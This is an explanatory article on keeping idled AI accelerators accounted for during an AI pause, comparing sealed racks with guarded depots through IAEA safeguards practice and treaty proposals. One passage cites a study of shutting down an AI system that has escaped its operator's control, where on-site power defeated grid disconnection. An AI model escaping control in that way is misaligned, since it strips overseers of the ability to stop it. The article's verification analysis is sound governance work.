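# Custody of idled AI accelerators: sealing them in place or moving them to guarded depots

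## Why idled AI chips need a custodian, and the two ways to keep them

Custody of idled AI accelerators means keeping AI chips switched off and accounted for while one or more governments enforce a shutdown of the data centers that used them. Accelerators are chips built to train and run AI models; the best-known are Nvidia's data-center GPUs and Google's TPUs. The chips could stay where they are, under seal, or be moved to a guarded depot. Governments and merchants have long faced similar choices with nuclear material, goods awaiting customs duty and weapons under a freeze, but no one yet has such experience with AI chips on a large scale.

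The question has become less remote in 2026. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) opens its case for a joint slowdown with an October AP-NORC poll, which found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Semafor reports that accelerationists dismiss the fear of superintelligence behind such plans. The tools for checking what a running chip computes are not ready. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, therefore concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that governments that agreed on a training halt now would probably have to close whole data centers and use inspectors and satellites to check on them.

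### What a stop order leaves to be proved

If a government orders a site with 100,000 accelerators to stop, the operator ends the running jobs and cuts power to the racks. These are the cabinets that hold the accelerators (72 or more in recent racks) and their power supply, cooling and network connections. If the accelerators are Nvidia H100s, which draw 700 watts each, the shutdown removes about 70 megawatts of load and the resulting waste heat. A foreign government with a thermal satellite could confirm that the site has gone cold.

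It could confirm little else. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists power draw and heat among the main signs by which outsiders can find and watch a data center. Both disappear on the day the order takes effect. An observer looking from above could not tell whether a cold building held 100,000 chips or 90,000.

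A rival government, which has presumably stopped its own sites in exchange, will therefore want evidence from inside. It will want to know how many accelerators the site held when it stopped, whether any have run since, and whether any have been removed or replaced with dead boards. The answers also have to stay reliable for as long as the pause lasts, since a count made in January is of little use in March if nobody has guarded the building in between. A custodian must be accountable for all this, and may be the owner of the chips, a government, a contractor or an international agency.

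Sites use different chips, so inspectors need a common unit for adding up their computing power. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single H100, which Scher and colleagues set at 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying that speed, in trillions, by 16 bits gives a "total processing performance" of 15,840, which can be compared with the figures for chips that calculate in other formats. The unit does not account for memory, which also matters for training, though Scher and colleagues think it matters less than speed.

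An accelerator that is switched off still needs a custodian because, unlike a power station, it is small enough to carry away and works just as well in another building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $31,000 each, so the chips at the site are worth some $3 billion. There are buyers for chips without papers, and Scher and colleagues think it likely that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

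Small losses can matter, too. The same paper calculates how long a cluster of a given size needs to perform 10^24 operations, the amount above which its draft would forbid a training run. It assumes 8-bit arithmetic and chips that achieve half their peak speed. The figures below apply that calculation to chips missing from the site.

| H100s missing | Share of the site | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
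|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100% | under 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 10% | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | 1% | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1% | 117 days |
| 16 | 0.016% | 2 years |

These times somewhat overstate the danger, because they assume that the thief can also power, cool and network the chips, and because 10^24 operations is a modest amount. About 30 models had passed ten times that by 2025, according to a footnote in MIRI's *Summary* of the draft. For a run of 10^25 operations, a thief with 100 chips would need more than three years, and one with 1,000 chips about four months. Losing one chip in a hundred is therefore serious at a single site of this size, and losing one in a thousand becomes serious if it happens at ten such sites and the chips end up together. These times apply only to training. Someone who wants to run an existing model can start as soon as the chips have power.

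### Two arrangements and four tests

Sealing in place leaves the idled accelerators installed in their data center, secured by seals and monitored through cameras and inspections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the closest equivalent in the literature on AI treaties, a low-technology option in which inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and set up cameras, chiefly to ensure that declared chips do not leave. These inspections could begin at once if inspectors can enter the data centers.

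In the other arrangement, technicians remove the accelerators from the data center and the custodian moves them to a guarded depot. The depot's keeper might post a bond, a financial guarantee that it forfeits if any accelerators leave without permission.

The choice between sealing chips in place and moving them to depots depends on four factors, one of which is inspection effort. If chips are sealed in place, there are as many sites to inspect as there are data centers, and inspectors must keep returning to each. A few depots would mean fewer sites to watch, but the chips would need a great deal of handling on the way in and again on the way out.

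Restart speed is the least straightforward of the four, because a quick restart is both useful and dangerous. Owners who expect the pause to end want their racks left intact. But if an owner can lawfully switch a rack on in a week, a government can unlawfully do the same. This is called breakout, when a host government (the one on whose territory the chips sit) openly abandons the arrangement to use them.

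Theft is one form of diversion, which is any removal or use of idled chips against the rules, whoever is responsible. A depot concentrates the guards, but moving chips there exposes them to theft, because loose chips in crates are easier to steal than chips bolted into a rack.

The remaining risk is seizure by the host government, against which locks offer limited protection. A state that controls the police and army around a building can enter it, whether the chips are in sealed racks or on depot shelves. Custody can change how soon others notice a seizure, how long it takes to make the chips usable, and whether they are in that state's territory at all.

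### What the existing proposals provide

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, wrote in *d/acc* (January 2025) that his first preference was to make people liable for the harm their AI does. If he became convinced that liability was too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by about 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment, to give humanity more time to prepare. He pointed to existing proposals for registering hardware and verifying its location. He also described a more elaborate method, in which industrial AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that lets it run only if it receives signatures each week from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would authorize every device or none, so nobody could keep one cluster running while the rest were shut down.

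Under this scheme, a chip idles when it stops receiving signatures, so nobody has to seal or move it. Custody would be much less demanding, since a stolen chip would be useless to anyone who could not defeat the lock. But Buterin had newly produced hardware in mind, and the accelerators already in data centers have no such lock. A stop order for those chips would have to rely on law and physical control. Buterin distrusted legally imposed shutdowns because they invite exemptions, above all for armed forces, and that concern applies to any custodian.

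The MIRI draft, published in November 2025, contains much fuller custody terms. Article V applies to any set of accelerators with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity that share a site or a fast network. A single recent 72-chip rack exceeds this threshold. The threshold is a compromise, chosen because smaller clusters are harder to find, few individuals own half a million dollars' worth of chips, and a cluster of that size would need two years to complete a forbidden training run.

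Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each party must locate and inventory all such clusters and consolidate them in facilities that it declares to the Coalition Technical Body, the draft's inspectorate. It must also hand over a register listing the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. The 120-day deadline looks optimistic, because in the draft's own appendix, authorities are still tracking down clusters of between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents in the second year.

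A party that plans to transfer registered accelerators, even within its own borders, must give the Technical Body 14 days' notice and wait for its approval, and inspectors may watch the move. In an emergency, the party reports the move as soon as it can, and the Technical Body checks afterwards. Broken, surplus and decommissioned chips count as working ones until the Technical Body has certified their destruction, and nobody may salvage or resell their parts without authorization. Accelerators do fail, so without certification a custodian could write off working chips by claiming they were broken.

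Most of the chips would still run, because the draft permits the use of existing models under supervision. Article VII requires an operator to power off hardware if the Technical Body finds that it cannot be sufficiently sure the hardware is not doing prohibited work. On-site inspectors, or another approved mechanism, must then continually verify that the hardware stays off. The draft leaves the Technical Body to decide how they do this.

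Scher and colleagues base the choice of location on the size of the site. Data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents can generally become monitored facilities where they stand, and their owners keep title to the chips. Chips in clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents, or at any site that nobody can adequately secure, have to move to a larger data center, where the owner can keep using them remotely. They warn that this may take time, since the extra capacity may have to be built first. A depot for chips that are to stay off would need neither the computing halls nor the power supply of a data center, but the draft does not cover that option.

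It comes closest in Article XV, on withdrawal. A state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice. During that time it must either send its covered clusters abroad, into custody that the treaty's Executive Council (at first the United States and China) has approved, or permanently disable them. Sending them abroad is full removal, but it depends on the cooperation of a government that has just announced it is leaving the treaty.

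The third proposal, Plan A, appeared in July 2026. Its full text, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, describes a scenario in which the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast. Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, describes how it handles chips in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down the existing ones, and then move the chips to licensed data centers, or "whitesites", which the other side's auditors may inspect. Alexander adds in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that chip buyers must register with the government and get its permission to resell. The plan also deliberately leaves each side able to destroy the other's computing power.

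Plan A estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI, using public information, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, about 78%, to the companies that own them. Governments with access to sales records should do much better, though nobody has tested how much. Even if Plan A's estimate is right, the missing 1.5% would be around 300,000 chips, or three sites like the one in the example. Plan A accepts this because it calculates that a cheat with that share would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The MIRI draft, by contrast, sets its threshold at 16 chips. A custodian who loses a few chips is therefore tolerable on Plan A's view but much harder to accept on MIRI's.

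Whitesites, like the monitored facilities in the MIRI draft, are for chips that are in use. According to Astral Codex Ten, the technology for monitoring them would take one to two years to prepare. Scher and colleagues consider two to five more years a fair estimate for secure controls built into the chips themselves. A pause that began before then would leave a large stock of accelerators with no permitted use. Together with Buterin's figure of one or two years, these estimates suggest that custody should be able to last anywhere from one to five years.

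None of the three proposals, as published or as Alexander describes it, compares sealing chips in place with moving them to a depot. The comparison is also missing from the wider literature that Koopmanschap and Barten sorted. They tabulated the measures in eight proposals for AI agreements and found that only one, the MIRI draft, included consolidating chips in monitored facilities. Their tables have no entry for storing idled chips anywhere else. They think verified power-off, with complete shutdown as a last resort, is enough to keep monitored chips from breaking an agreement, because the operator of a centralized facility can cut the power to every chip from a single point. This is a good argument that power-off can stop the chips but a weaker one that it can keep them stopped, since whoever controls that point can also restore the power, and Koopmanschap and Barten expressly leave questions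 of sovereignty out of their analysis.

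## Sealing racks where they stand

Accelerators sealed in place stay in the owner's building, where the owner can still turn them on. The seals should let an inspector who returns after a month tell whether anyone has opened a rack, removed an accelerator or turned one on. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, has used seals and cameras to monitor uranium and plutonium for decades, and calls these measures "containment and surveillance". The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary describes them as a complement to counting and measuring the material, which remain the basis of the agency's work.

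Seals and cameras together provide continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that lets an inspector trust an earlier count without repeating it. If inspectors counted 7,200 accelerators in January, and the seals and camera images show that nobody has reached them since, there are still 7,200 in March. The record covers only what happened after the count, so it cannot correct a mistake in the January count.

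Suppose those 7,200 accelerators fill one data hall, in 100 racks of 72. A site with 100,000 accelerators would have about 14 such halls.

### Counting the accelerators and cutting their power

Inspectors should count the accelerators while the racks are still on. In a common 72-chip design, each rack has 18 removable trays with four accelerators apiece. Inspectors can confirm that each tray is in its slot by checking its serial number against the operator's list. They cannot see the chips inside, but management software can list each accelerator's electronic identity, and a short test computation can show that it works. After the racks are shut down, inspectors would have to turn the power back on to repeat these electronic checks.

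An operator could cheat by carrying counted trays to a hall that the inspectors have not reached yet. The IAEA glossary lists such borrowing between facilities as a concealment method, and one purpose it gives for seals is to keep inspectors from verifying the same item twice. Inspectors at a data center would therefore seal each rack as soon as they had counted it. If they plan to reopen the rack the next morning, sealing tape that shows damage when lifted may be enough. The IAEA's 2011 equipment handbook limits the use of such tape to 24 hours or less.

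Inspectors can also seal first and count later. The IAEA sometimes uses seals to "freeze" unverified material until it can take measurements. On the day of a stop order, a small team could seal the doors of all 14 halls, and counting teams could count the racks over the following weeks. Intact seals would show that nothing was removed after the doors closed, but not what the operator had removed earlier. The counting teams would also have to switch racks back on, under supervision, for the electronic checks.

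Technicians next isolate the power by opening the breaker that feeds each rack and unplugging the rack, and inspectors seal the open breaker or the empty socket. An intact seal is evidence that no current reached the rack by that route. The low-technology inspections in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* are mainly about keeping chips in the building and do not include this step.

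Having the electricity company disconnect the whole site may be an unreliable substitute for sealing the racks. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) examined grid disconnection for a different emergency, in which US authorities need to stop an AI system that has escaped its operator's control. They place it last in a sequence of six responses, after shutdown by the data center's operator and forced disconnection from the network, and consider it a weak backstop at best. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues also conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power at short notice.

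The legal delay matters less for a planned pause, which would presumably come with its own legal authority and some warning. On-site generation matters more, because a pause may last for years. An owner with gas turbines on site, or with fuel deliveries for backup generators, could keep accelerators running throughout, even with the grid connection cut.

Isolating each rack largely solves this problem, since electricity from the grid, the generators and the batteries normally reaches the racks through the same distribution equipment. But somebody could run a new cable to a rack. A hundred H100s draw only 70 kilowatts, which a generator on a trailer can supply.

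Inspectors would therefore want a second sign of activity that does not depend on the wiring. Heat is a good candidate, because accelerators turn practically all of their electricity into it. The IAEA already checks the power of some research reactors in this way. According to the IAEA handbook, an instrument measures the temperature and flow of the water in the reactor's primary cooling loop and calculates the energy produced. The same physics applies to a liquid-cooled rack:

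heat output = coolant flow × heat capacity of the coolant × rise in temperature

A 72-chip rack that draws 120 kilowatts would warm a flow of two liters of water per second by about 14°C. If it were the only rack running in a hall of 100, a meter on the common pipe that carries water from all the racks would show a rise of just 0.14°C, which is easy to miss. Each rack therefore needs its own meter, unless the operator stops the flow altogether. Stopping the flow is even better evidence that the racks are idle, because liquid-cooled accelerators soon overheat without coolant.

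### Closing the racks

A seal joins the movable parts of an enclosure, such as the two doors of a rack, so that nobody can get in without opening the seal or breaking the enclosure. Inspectors have to examine the seal, the wire or cable that fastens the enclosure, and the enclosure itself, because someone could get in through a loose back panel and leave the seal intact.

The IAEA's passive seals have no electronics and can be used only once. Its traditional metal seal is a small cap that closes on a wire. Inspectors remove it and take it to headquarters in Vienna, where staff compare the scratches and smears of solder inside the cap with images made before its use. According to the IAEA handbook, staff check about 20,000 seals a year this way, and the work is very labor intensive. The method would suit a data center badly because inspectors would not find out that a rack had been opened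 until after they had left the site.

The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes a gradual change to a replacement now in use, the "field verifiable passive seal", which inspectors can check on the spot. The IAEA makes it from aluminum and polycarbonate, with patterns etched into the surfaces to make copies detectable, and it needs no tools, batteries or maintenance. Nuclear Engineering International reports that inspectors read it with a device that combines a special lens, a light and custom software. Inspectors can also check an older fiber-optic seal on site. Its loop is a bundle of plastic fibers whose ends form a random pattern inside the seal, and inspectors shine light through the fibers and compare the pattern with a reference image.

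Active seals contain a battery and a circuit that continuously monitors the loop. The model described in the IAEA handbook sends a pulse of light through an optical fiber about eight times a second and records the date, time and duration of every opening. If somebody breaks into its housing, the seal erases the cryptographic keys used to authenticate its messages. The fiber can be more than a kilometer long, enough to run through a whole row of racks, and up to 32 seals can share one connection. By mid-2025 the IAEA had begun to replace this model with a newer one, the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, at eight facilities in four countries.

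Passive seals seem the better choice for racks that nobody needs to open during the pause, because they are simple and have no battery to run down. Electronic seals are worth their extra complexity where technicians need regular access, because they can be closed again and they record how long they were open, whereas a passive seal needs replacing each time someone opens it.

A typical rack is harder to seal securely than a cask for spent reactor fuel. The cask has thick walls and a heavy lid, while the rack has perforated doors, removable side panels and openings for cables and hoses. Inspectors would have to cover the larger openings and secure the panels, or someone could reach the accelerators without breaking the seal on the doors.

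Two IAEA techniques could reduce the work of sealing and inspecting racks. One is to seal a cask to an immovable object, so that inspectors do not have to lift it to examine the bottom. If each rack were sealed to its neighbor, inspectors would not have to examine the side panels between them. The other is a laser system that detects anyone who enters a defined area. The IAEA describes it as an efficient alternative to sealing casks one by one, and at the end of 2024 it was in use at five facilities in four countries. A laser curtain along the front of a row could replace many rack seals if a second curtain covered the back and both had a reliable power supply.

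None of these devices keeps anybody out. The IAEA handbook states that the agency's seals do not provide physical protection and were not designed to. A seal can show a returning inspector that someone has been inside, but stopping an intruder requires locks and guards. In 2003, explosives went missing from bunkers in Iraq that the IAEA had sealed. Seals can also fail to reveal an entry, since researchers have defeated them in laboratory tests. Partly for this reason, the IAEA has independent experts look for weaknesses in every sealing system it authorizes.

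### Watching the aisles and the doors

Cameras show what happens around the seals. According to the IAEA handbook, they are most effective in storage areas such as spent-fuel ponds, where little goes on that could be mistaken for a removal. An idle data hall should be even easier to watch than a pond. Anyone handling a tray there would need to explain why, whereas in a working hall technicians pull out faulty trays all the time, and inspectors could not tell repair from theft on camera.

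The cameras must cover the whole area and take pictures often enough to capture any removal at least twice, so that the images show which way the item went. Heavy nuclear items move slowly, so the interval between pictures can be fairly long. But if a practiced technician needs one minute to pull a tray and carry it out of view, the cameras must take a picture at least every 30 seconds, and every ten seconds would give a reasonable margin. At ten-second intervals, an older IAEA camera that stores 150,000 images would fill its memory card in 17 days.

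The IAEA's current cameras are more capable. The handbook presented them in 2011 as the "next generation surveillance system". They can take up to one image per second, and a single camera can capture as many as four separate views. The images are encrypted, and an electronically sealed core protects the sensitive parts, so outsiders can replace other components without casting doubt on the images. An article in the IAEA's *Bulletin* adds that batteries can run the cameras for long periods without outside power. Two inspectorates can also use the same camera without extra security measures. This would be valuable in a pause between rivals, because American and Chinese inspectors could rely on the same images instead of installing separate cameras.

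Cameras need light and electricity, but the inspectors have just cut power to the hall. Without light, the camera record becomes inconclusive. The hall therefore needs a separate power supply for cameras, lamps, electronic seals and fire detectors that is too small to run a rack. The IAEA has a battery-powered backup lamp.

Someone also has to review the camera images. If each of the 14 halls had 20 cameras, each taking one image every ten seconds, they would produce about 2.4 million images a day. Nearly all would show the same motionless racks, so software could discard most of them. By mid-2025 the IAEA had authorized deep-learning image review at seven facilities in Canada, and it reports that this greatly reduces inspectors' review time.

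The supply of cameras may be a tighter limit. Five large sites, at 280 cameras each, would need as many as the IAEA maintains worldwide. The agency has repeatedly tried and failed to find commercial models that meet its requirements. It planned to replace its older cameras between 2012 and 2020, but in 2025 the work was still not quite complete. That pace reflects ordinary budgets and the normal life of the equipment, and governments in a hurry could surely go faster. Even so, the first months of a pause would probably depend on the data centers' own security cameras, whose recordings the owner can edit.

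The aim is to leave a data hall with only one unsealed exit. The IAEA applies seals and cameras to every credible route across a facility's boundary, so that material can leave only at declared points where inspectors measure it. A data hall may have a main entrance, a loading door and several fire exits. Inspectors can seal the loading door, but fire exits have to open from inside. A seal that breaks when someone pushes the door is ideal for fire exits because it leaves them usable and shows when one has been opened. In normal use, everyone goes through the main entrance, where a camera and an electronic lock record who came in, when, and for how long.

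Nuclear inspectors can put radiation detectors at such an entrance to register fuel that passes through. Accelerators emit nothing comparable, so guards would have to search bags, screen people with metal detectors and X-ray crates. Inspectors can then check the door log against the other records. If a rack seal records an opening at 2 a.m. and the door log shows nobody in the hall at that hour, one of the two is wrong, and inspectors know which rack and what time to investigate.

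### Returning to check

On a return visit, inspectors examine the seals and the panels around them, compare the door log with the camera images, and confirm that the breakers are still open. They might also open a few racks at random and read the serial numbers. How often they need to return depends on how many inspectors are available and how small a loss they must detect.

Remote data transmission makes the visits less urgent. The IAEA has used it since 1997 to send data from cameras, seals and other sensors to its offices, and by 2010 it had connected 233 systems. Its computers collect data on the equipment's condition every night, so technicians can find a failing camera before it stops recording. The IAEA handbook compares the monthly running cost to that of a home internet connection. A data center's owner may object to a permanent link out of a hall full of valuable hardware. A separate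 line for encrypted inspection data, with no connection to the site's own network, would address much of that objection.

The link matters more for accelerators than for most nuclear material. Even if the hall's 7,200 chips were no faster than H100s, together they could perform 10^24 operations, the MIRI draft's limit for a training run, in less than two days. Inspectors who relied on monthly visits would learn of such a run weeks too late.

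Equipment also fails without tampering. The IAEA reports that its digital cameras, electronic seals and other field systems had more than 99.9% availability, meaning fewer than one failure per 1,000 uses. Even at that rate, a site with an electronic seal on each of its 1,389 racks could expect about one failure in every round of checks. Inspectors therefore need a procedure for handling alarms that are probably caused by equipment faults.

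The IAEA's main protection is to pair devices that do not fail in the same way. Where material is hard to reach, it often covers a diversion route with two independent devices, such as two different types of seal or a seal and a camera, so that no single fault or act of tampering can disable both. In a data hall, a passive seal on the rack and a battery-backed camera in the aisle would be a much better pair than two electronic seals on the same power supply, since one power cut could disable both seals.

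How much inspectors must recount depends on whether the seals, the cameras or both have failed. If a camera fails but every rack seal and panel is intact, they can repair the camera and keep the old count. If a rack seal breaks while the camera is working, the images may show that a technician knocked it with a ladder. Inspectors can then replace the seal, and a cautious team would also check the 72 accelerators inside. If a seal and the camera covering it fail together, there is no evidence of what happened in the meantime, so the team has to verify everything the seal protected. The IAEA glossary similarly explains that an anomaly in the seals or cameras does not necessarily mean that material is gone, and that only verifying the material itself can settle the matter.

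For accelerators, that verification would require inspectors to either open the trays or power up the rack and repeat the first day's electronic checks. Reading the 18 serial numbers would confirm that the trays are present, but someone may have removed the chips inside them.

A recount during a shutdown can establish where the accelerators are, but not whether they were used while nobody was watching. A chip that ran for six weeks and then went back to its slot has the same serial number as before. The machine may log its operating hours, but the owner could have altered the log. Only an independent record from the breaker seals, heat sensors or power meters can show whether the accelerators were used, which is a good reason to keep those devices on a different power supply and data link from the cameras.

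If the whole record ends, the loss may be permanent. Anna Erickson of the Georgia Institute of Technology writes of North Korea that losing seals or cameras also means losing confidence about what is happening at the facilities. Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, reports that the first goal of any return visit to Iran was to be checking the IAEA's old seals.

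### Choosing what to seal

Inspectors can seal trays, racks, cages, whole halls or the power supply. Sealing smaller units takes more seals, but inspectors have fewer accelerators to recount when a seal breaks. The figures below are for a site with 100,000 accelerators in 72-chip racks, with 20 racks in a cage and one seal per unit.

| Unit sealed | Seals needed | Accelerators in doubt after one broken seal | Main weakness |
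|---|---|---|---|
| Tray | 25,000 | 4 | Number of seals to attach and check |
| Rack | 1,389 | 72 | Thin panels and openings for cables and hoses |
| Cage | 70 | 1,440 | Gaps above the cage and under a raised floor |
| Hall | 14 | 7,200 | Frequent entry for upkeep |
| Power feed | Depends on the wiring | None, but they may have run | No evidence of where the chips are |

Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the IAEA verified more than 24,000 seals, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and carried out almost 3,000 field verifications. The IAEA's own figures for 2023 were 26,000 seals and 1,376 cameras, so the totals have changed little. Sealing every tray at a single large AI site would take about as many seals as the agency checks worldwide in a year. Sealing every rack would take about 6% of that number,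 which is demanding but conceivable for one site. Sealing every rack at a hundred such sites would take almost 139,000 seals. Even if inspectors checked each seal only once a year, that would be nearly six times the IAEA's annual total.

Cost is unlikely to prevent sealing. All the equipment in the IAEA's safeguards registry, some 55,600 items including laboratory instruments and computers, cost about €259 million. The accelerators at one site with 100,000 H100s were worth roughly ten times as much at 2025 prices. But attaching and checking the seals takes trained people, who are harder to get quickly than equipment.

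Sealing individual racks looks best for most sites. Sealing a cage around them may be better in older halls where the racks are too flimsy to close properly, or where a cage is already in place. Either arrangement should also include seals on the power feed to help detect use, since rack and cage seals mainly help detect movement. The hall door would then need a lock and a log, but opening it would not put the count of accelerators in doubt.

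### Upkeep behind the seals

An idle data center still needs maintenance. Many recent racks contain liquid coolant, usually water with additives that prevent corrosion and bacterial growth. If the coolant stands untreated for months, it can damage the narrow channels that cool the chips. Backup batteries age and have to be tested or replaced, and lithium ones can catch fire. Fire codes and insurers will require regular tests of smoke detectors, alarms and extinguishing systems whether or not the accelerators are running. The air must also stay dry enough to prevent condensation.

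Each of these tasks brings people into the hall, and some require access to the racks. If the only seal were on the hall door, a single maintenance visit would leave inspectors unsure whether all 7,200 accelerators were still in place. One visit a month to each of the 14 halls would mean 168 openings a year, and inspectors would have to either repeat about 1.2 million accelerator checks or accompany the technicians every time. If the racks were sealed, technicians could test a smoke detector on the ceiling while a camera recorded them, and inspectors would not need to recount the accelerators.

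Sealing works better if as little upkeep as possible remains inside the sealed boundary. Before sealing the racks, technicians can remove the batteries and store them elsewhere. They can also drain the coolant and fill the pipes with dry nitrogen, which removes the need to treat the liquid and makes it harder to run the accelerators unnoticed. Restarting then takes longer, because someone has to refill and test the system at the end of the pause. An owner who wants to keep the coolant circulating could use pumps and valves outside the racks, but inspectors would then lose the evidence that a dry pipe provides.

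Sealed racks will still have to be opened sometimes, and the IAEA has rules for such cases. A state normally has to notify the agency by the fastest means available if a seal has broken by accident or in an emergency, or if someone may have to remove it. The state and the agency can also agree in advance that seals may be removed after notice. Under the IAEA handbook, the operator's staff may attach an electronic seal, provided that an inspector verifies it before anyone detaches it. At a data center, a technician could give notice of a repair to a leaking hose, open the rack in view of a camera, do the work and close the seal again. The inspector would check the seal's record against the images at the next visit.

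Software could resolve most of these events. The IAEA glossary describes a "near real time system" that compares an operator's declarations with the facility's sensor records and confirms when they agree. The first such system is under development for Finland's underground repository for spent fuel. In a data center, a declared repair at rack 14 between ten and eleven should match a door entry, one seal opening and images from that aisle. An opening at rack 15 would have no matching declaration, so an inspector would have to investigate.

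The seals and cameras need maintenance too. The main batteries of the electronic seal described in the IAEA handbook last two years, so each seal without external power would need two battery changes during a five-year pause. A site with 1,389 of these seals on its racks would need nearly 2,800 changes. The batteries are in an outer housing, so IAEA staff can replace them without opening the protected part of the seal.

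Emergencies are harder to plan for. If a fire breaks out or a pipe bursts, emergency crews will cut through any seals in their way, and smoke or a power failure may keep the cameras from recording the racks. Inspectors would then have to recount every rack whose seal had broken. They would also have reason to ask whether the emergency was genuine, since it would give an operator an excellent opportunity to remove accelerators. The inspectorate would therefore need the right to send people to the site at once, and guards would have to control what left the building until the inspectors arrived.

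## Moving accelerators to a guarded depot

A depot needs much less upkeep than a sealed data hall because the accelerators arrive drained, unplugged and boxed. Most of the work comes at the start, when technicians must dismantle machinery that was running a few days earlier and several organizations must move it to another building without losing track of any of it.

### From the data hall to the crate

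Nvidia's 72-accelerator rack, which several manufacturers build, is a good test case for moving accelerators because it is heavy, expensive and liquid-cooled. Supermicro's version weighs about 1.36 tonnes and has 18 compute trays that hold the accelerators, nine switch trays that connect them, and eight power shelves. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts the price of each accelerator at $37,000 for a B200 and $43,000 for the newer B300, so a rack contains $2.7 million to $3.1 million worth of chips. Replacing the whole rack would cost more, because those prices exclude servers and networking.

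The first step is to inventory the rack while it is still running. Operators already have part of this list, because NVIDIA's *Manual Addition of GB200/GB300 Rack Entries* has them enter each tray's network addresses in their management software. But an address identifies a network adapter, and software can change it, so the list should also include the serial numbers and electronic identities that inspectors would check before sealing a rack in place.

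Technicians then shut the rack down, isolate its power and close the coolant valves. In GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, an optional cooling unit inside the rack connects to the building's water through one-inch quick-disconnect couplings, so technicians can disconnect it without cutting pipes. Draining the rack takes longer because they must use dry gas to blow the remaining liquid out of the narrow channels above the chips.

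Leaving the liquid inside would save time but restrict where the rack could go. Lenovo's *Environmental specifications* for its version allow storage from −40 to 70°C if the rack is dry, and Lenovo ships it filled with pressurized nitrogen. With purified water inside, the minimum is 5°C. For a common mixture of water and 25% propylene glycol, Lenovo gives the minimum as both 10°C and 14°F (−10°C). One must be a misprint, so a careful custodian would drain the rack or assume the warmer limit.

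The next step is to label the network cables at both ends and then unplug them. Each compute tray in GIGABYTE's version has four fast network ports, one per accelerator, as well as slower management connections, so a site with 100,000 accelerators could have 100,000 fast cables to label. The wiring between accelerators in the same rack is much easier to deal with because it sits in four ready-made cartridges at the back and can stay there.

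The technicians can now move the rack whole or pull out its trays. Moving it whole keeps the 72 accelerators together in one crate, under one set of seals, and leaves the internal wiring undisturbed. Manufacturers already deliver racks this way, and HPE sells a ramp for getting them in and out of their crates. But the route to the loading dock must bear 1.36 tonnes on four small wheels, and few owners will have kept the crates.

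Two people can carry a tray, and trays fit on ordinary pallets. But moving trays separately means tracking 18 items per rack instead of one, each holding up to $172,000 worth of accelerators. A site with 100,000 accelerators would have to pack 25,000 trays in antistatic bags and padded boxes. Moving whole racks therefore seems better where the building allows it, at least when an accurate count matters more than storage space.

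Before closing a crate, the team checks the serial numbers against the list again, photographs the contents, and attaches indicators that change color if the crate tips or is hit hard. The inspector then seals the crate and weighs it. A good floor scale would reveal a missing tray, but not a tray whose accelerators had been replaced with metal plates.

### Who signs, and where the record can break

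A rack would change hands at least twice, once when the driver collects it and again when the depot's keeper receives it. At each handover, both parties and an inspector should sign the same record, which lists the crate number, seal number, weight and time. The inspector's signature is needed because the operator, the carrier and the keeper may all work for the same government or company. The inspector should also sign with the operator when the crate is closed, and with the keeper when it goes into storage.

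| Step | Who signs | How a gap can open |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the crate | Operator and inspector | Someone swaps a tray after the last electronic check |
| Loading the truck | Operator, driver and inspector | The crate waits overnight on an unwatched dock |
| Unloading at the depot | Driver, keeper and inspector | The truck made an unrecorded stop, or the keeper signs without checking the seals |
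| Placing in store | Keeper and inspector | Staff mix uncounted crates with counted ones |

Ordinary freight papers would not be enough to establish where an accelerator went missing. A carrier that signs for ten crates usually confirms only that it received ten crates in apparent good order, without knowing what is inside. If the depot then finds 71 accelerators in a rack that should hold 72, the operator and the carrier can blame each other. Nuclear inspectors call such a mismatch a shipper/receiver difference. Small differences are normal with uranium because measurements are never exact, but accelerators can be counted exactly, so any difference needs an explanation.

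The most dangerous gap is probably the first, the several hours of draining and unplugging between the last electronic check and the closing of the crate. For every rack, inspectors would need either to shorten this gap by sealing each tray's cover right after the check or to stay with the rack until it is in its crate.

On the road, an escort can report stops as they happen, and a location tracker gives the depot an independent record of the route. But the tracker shows the location of the truck or crate, not of the chips themselves. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that taking chips in transit becomes easier as the number needed for a violation falls, so a convoy that delivers 99% of its load may still have lost enough chips for a violation.

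At the depot, staff first put the crates in a separate receiving area, where they check the seals, weight and shock indicators and open any crate that looks wrong. Reading serial numbers is easy, but a full electronic check needs as much electricity as a running rack (125 to 135 kilowatts) and a way to remove the heat. A depot could install a cooling unit in a test bay. Supermicro sells one that releases up to 240 kilowatts of heat into the air and needs no water from the building.

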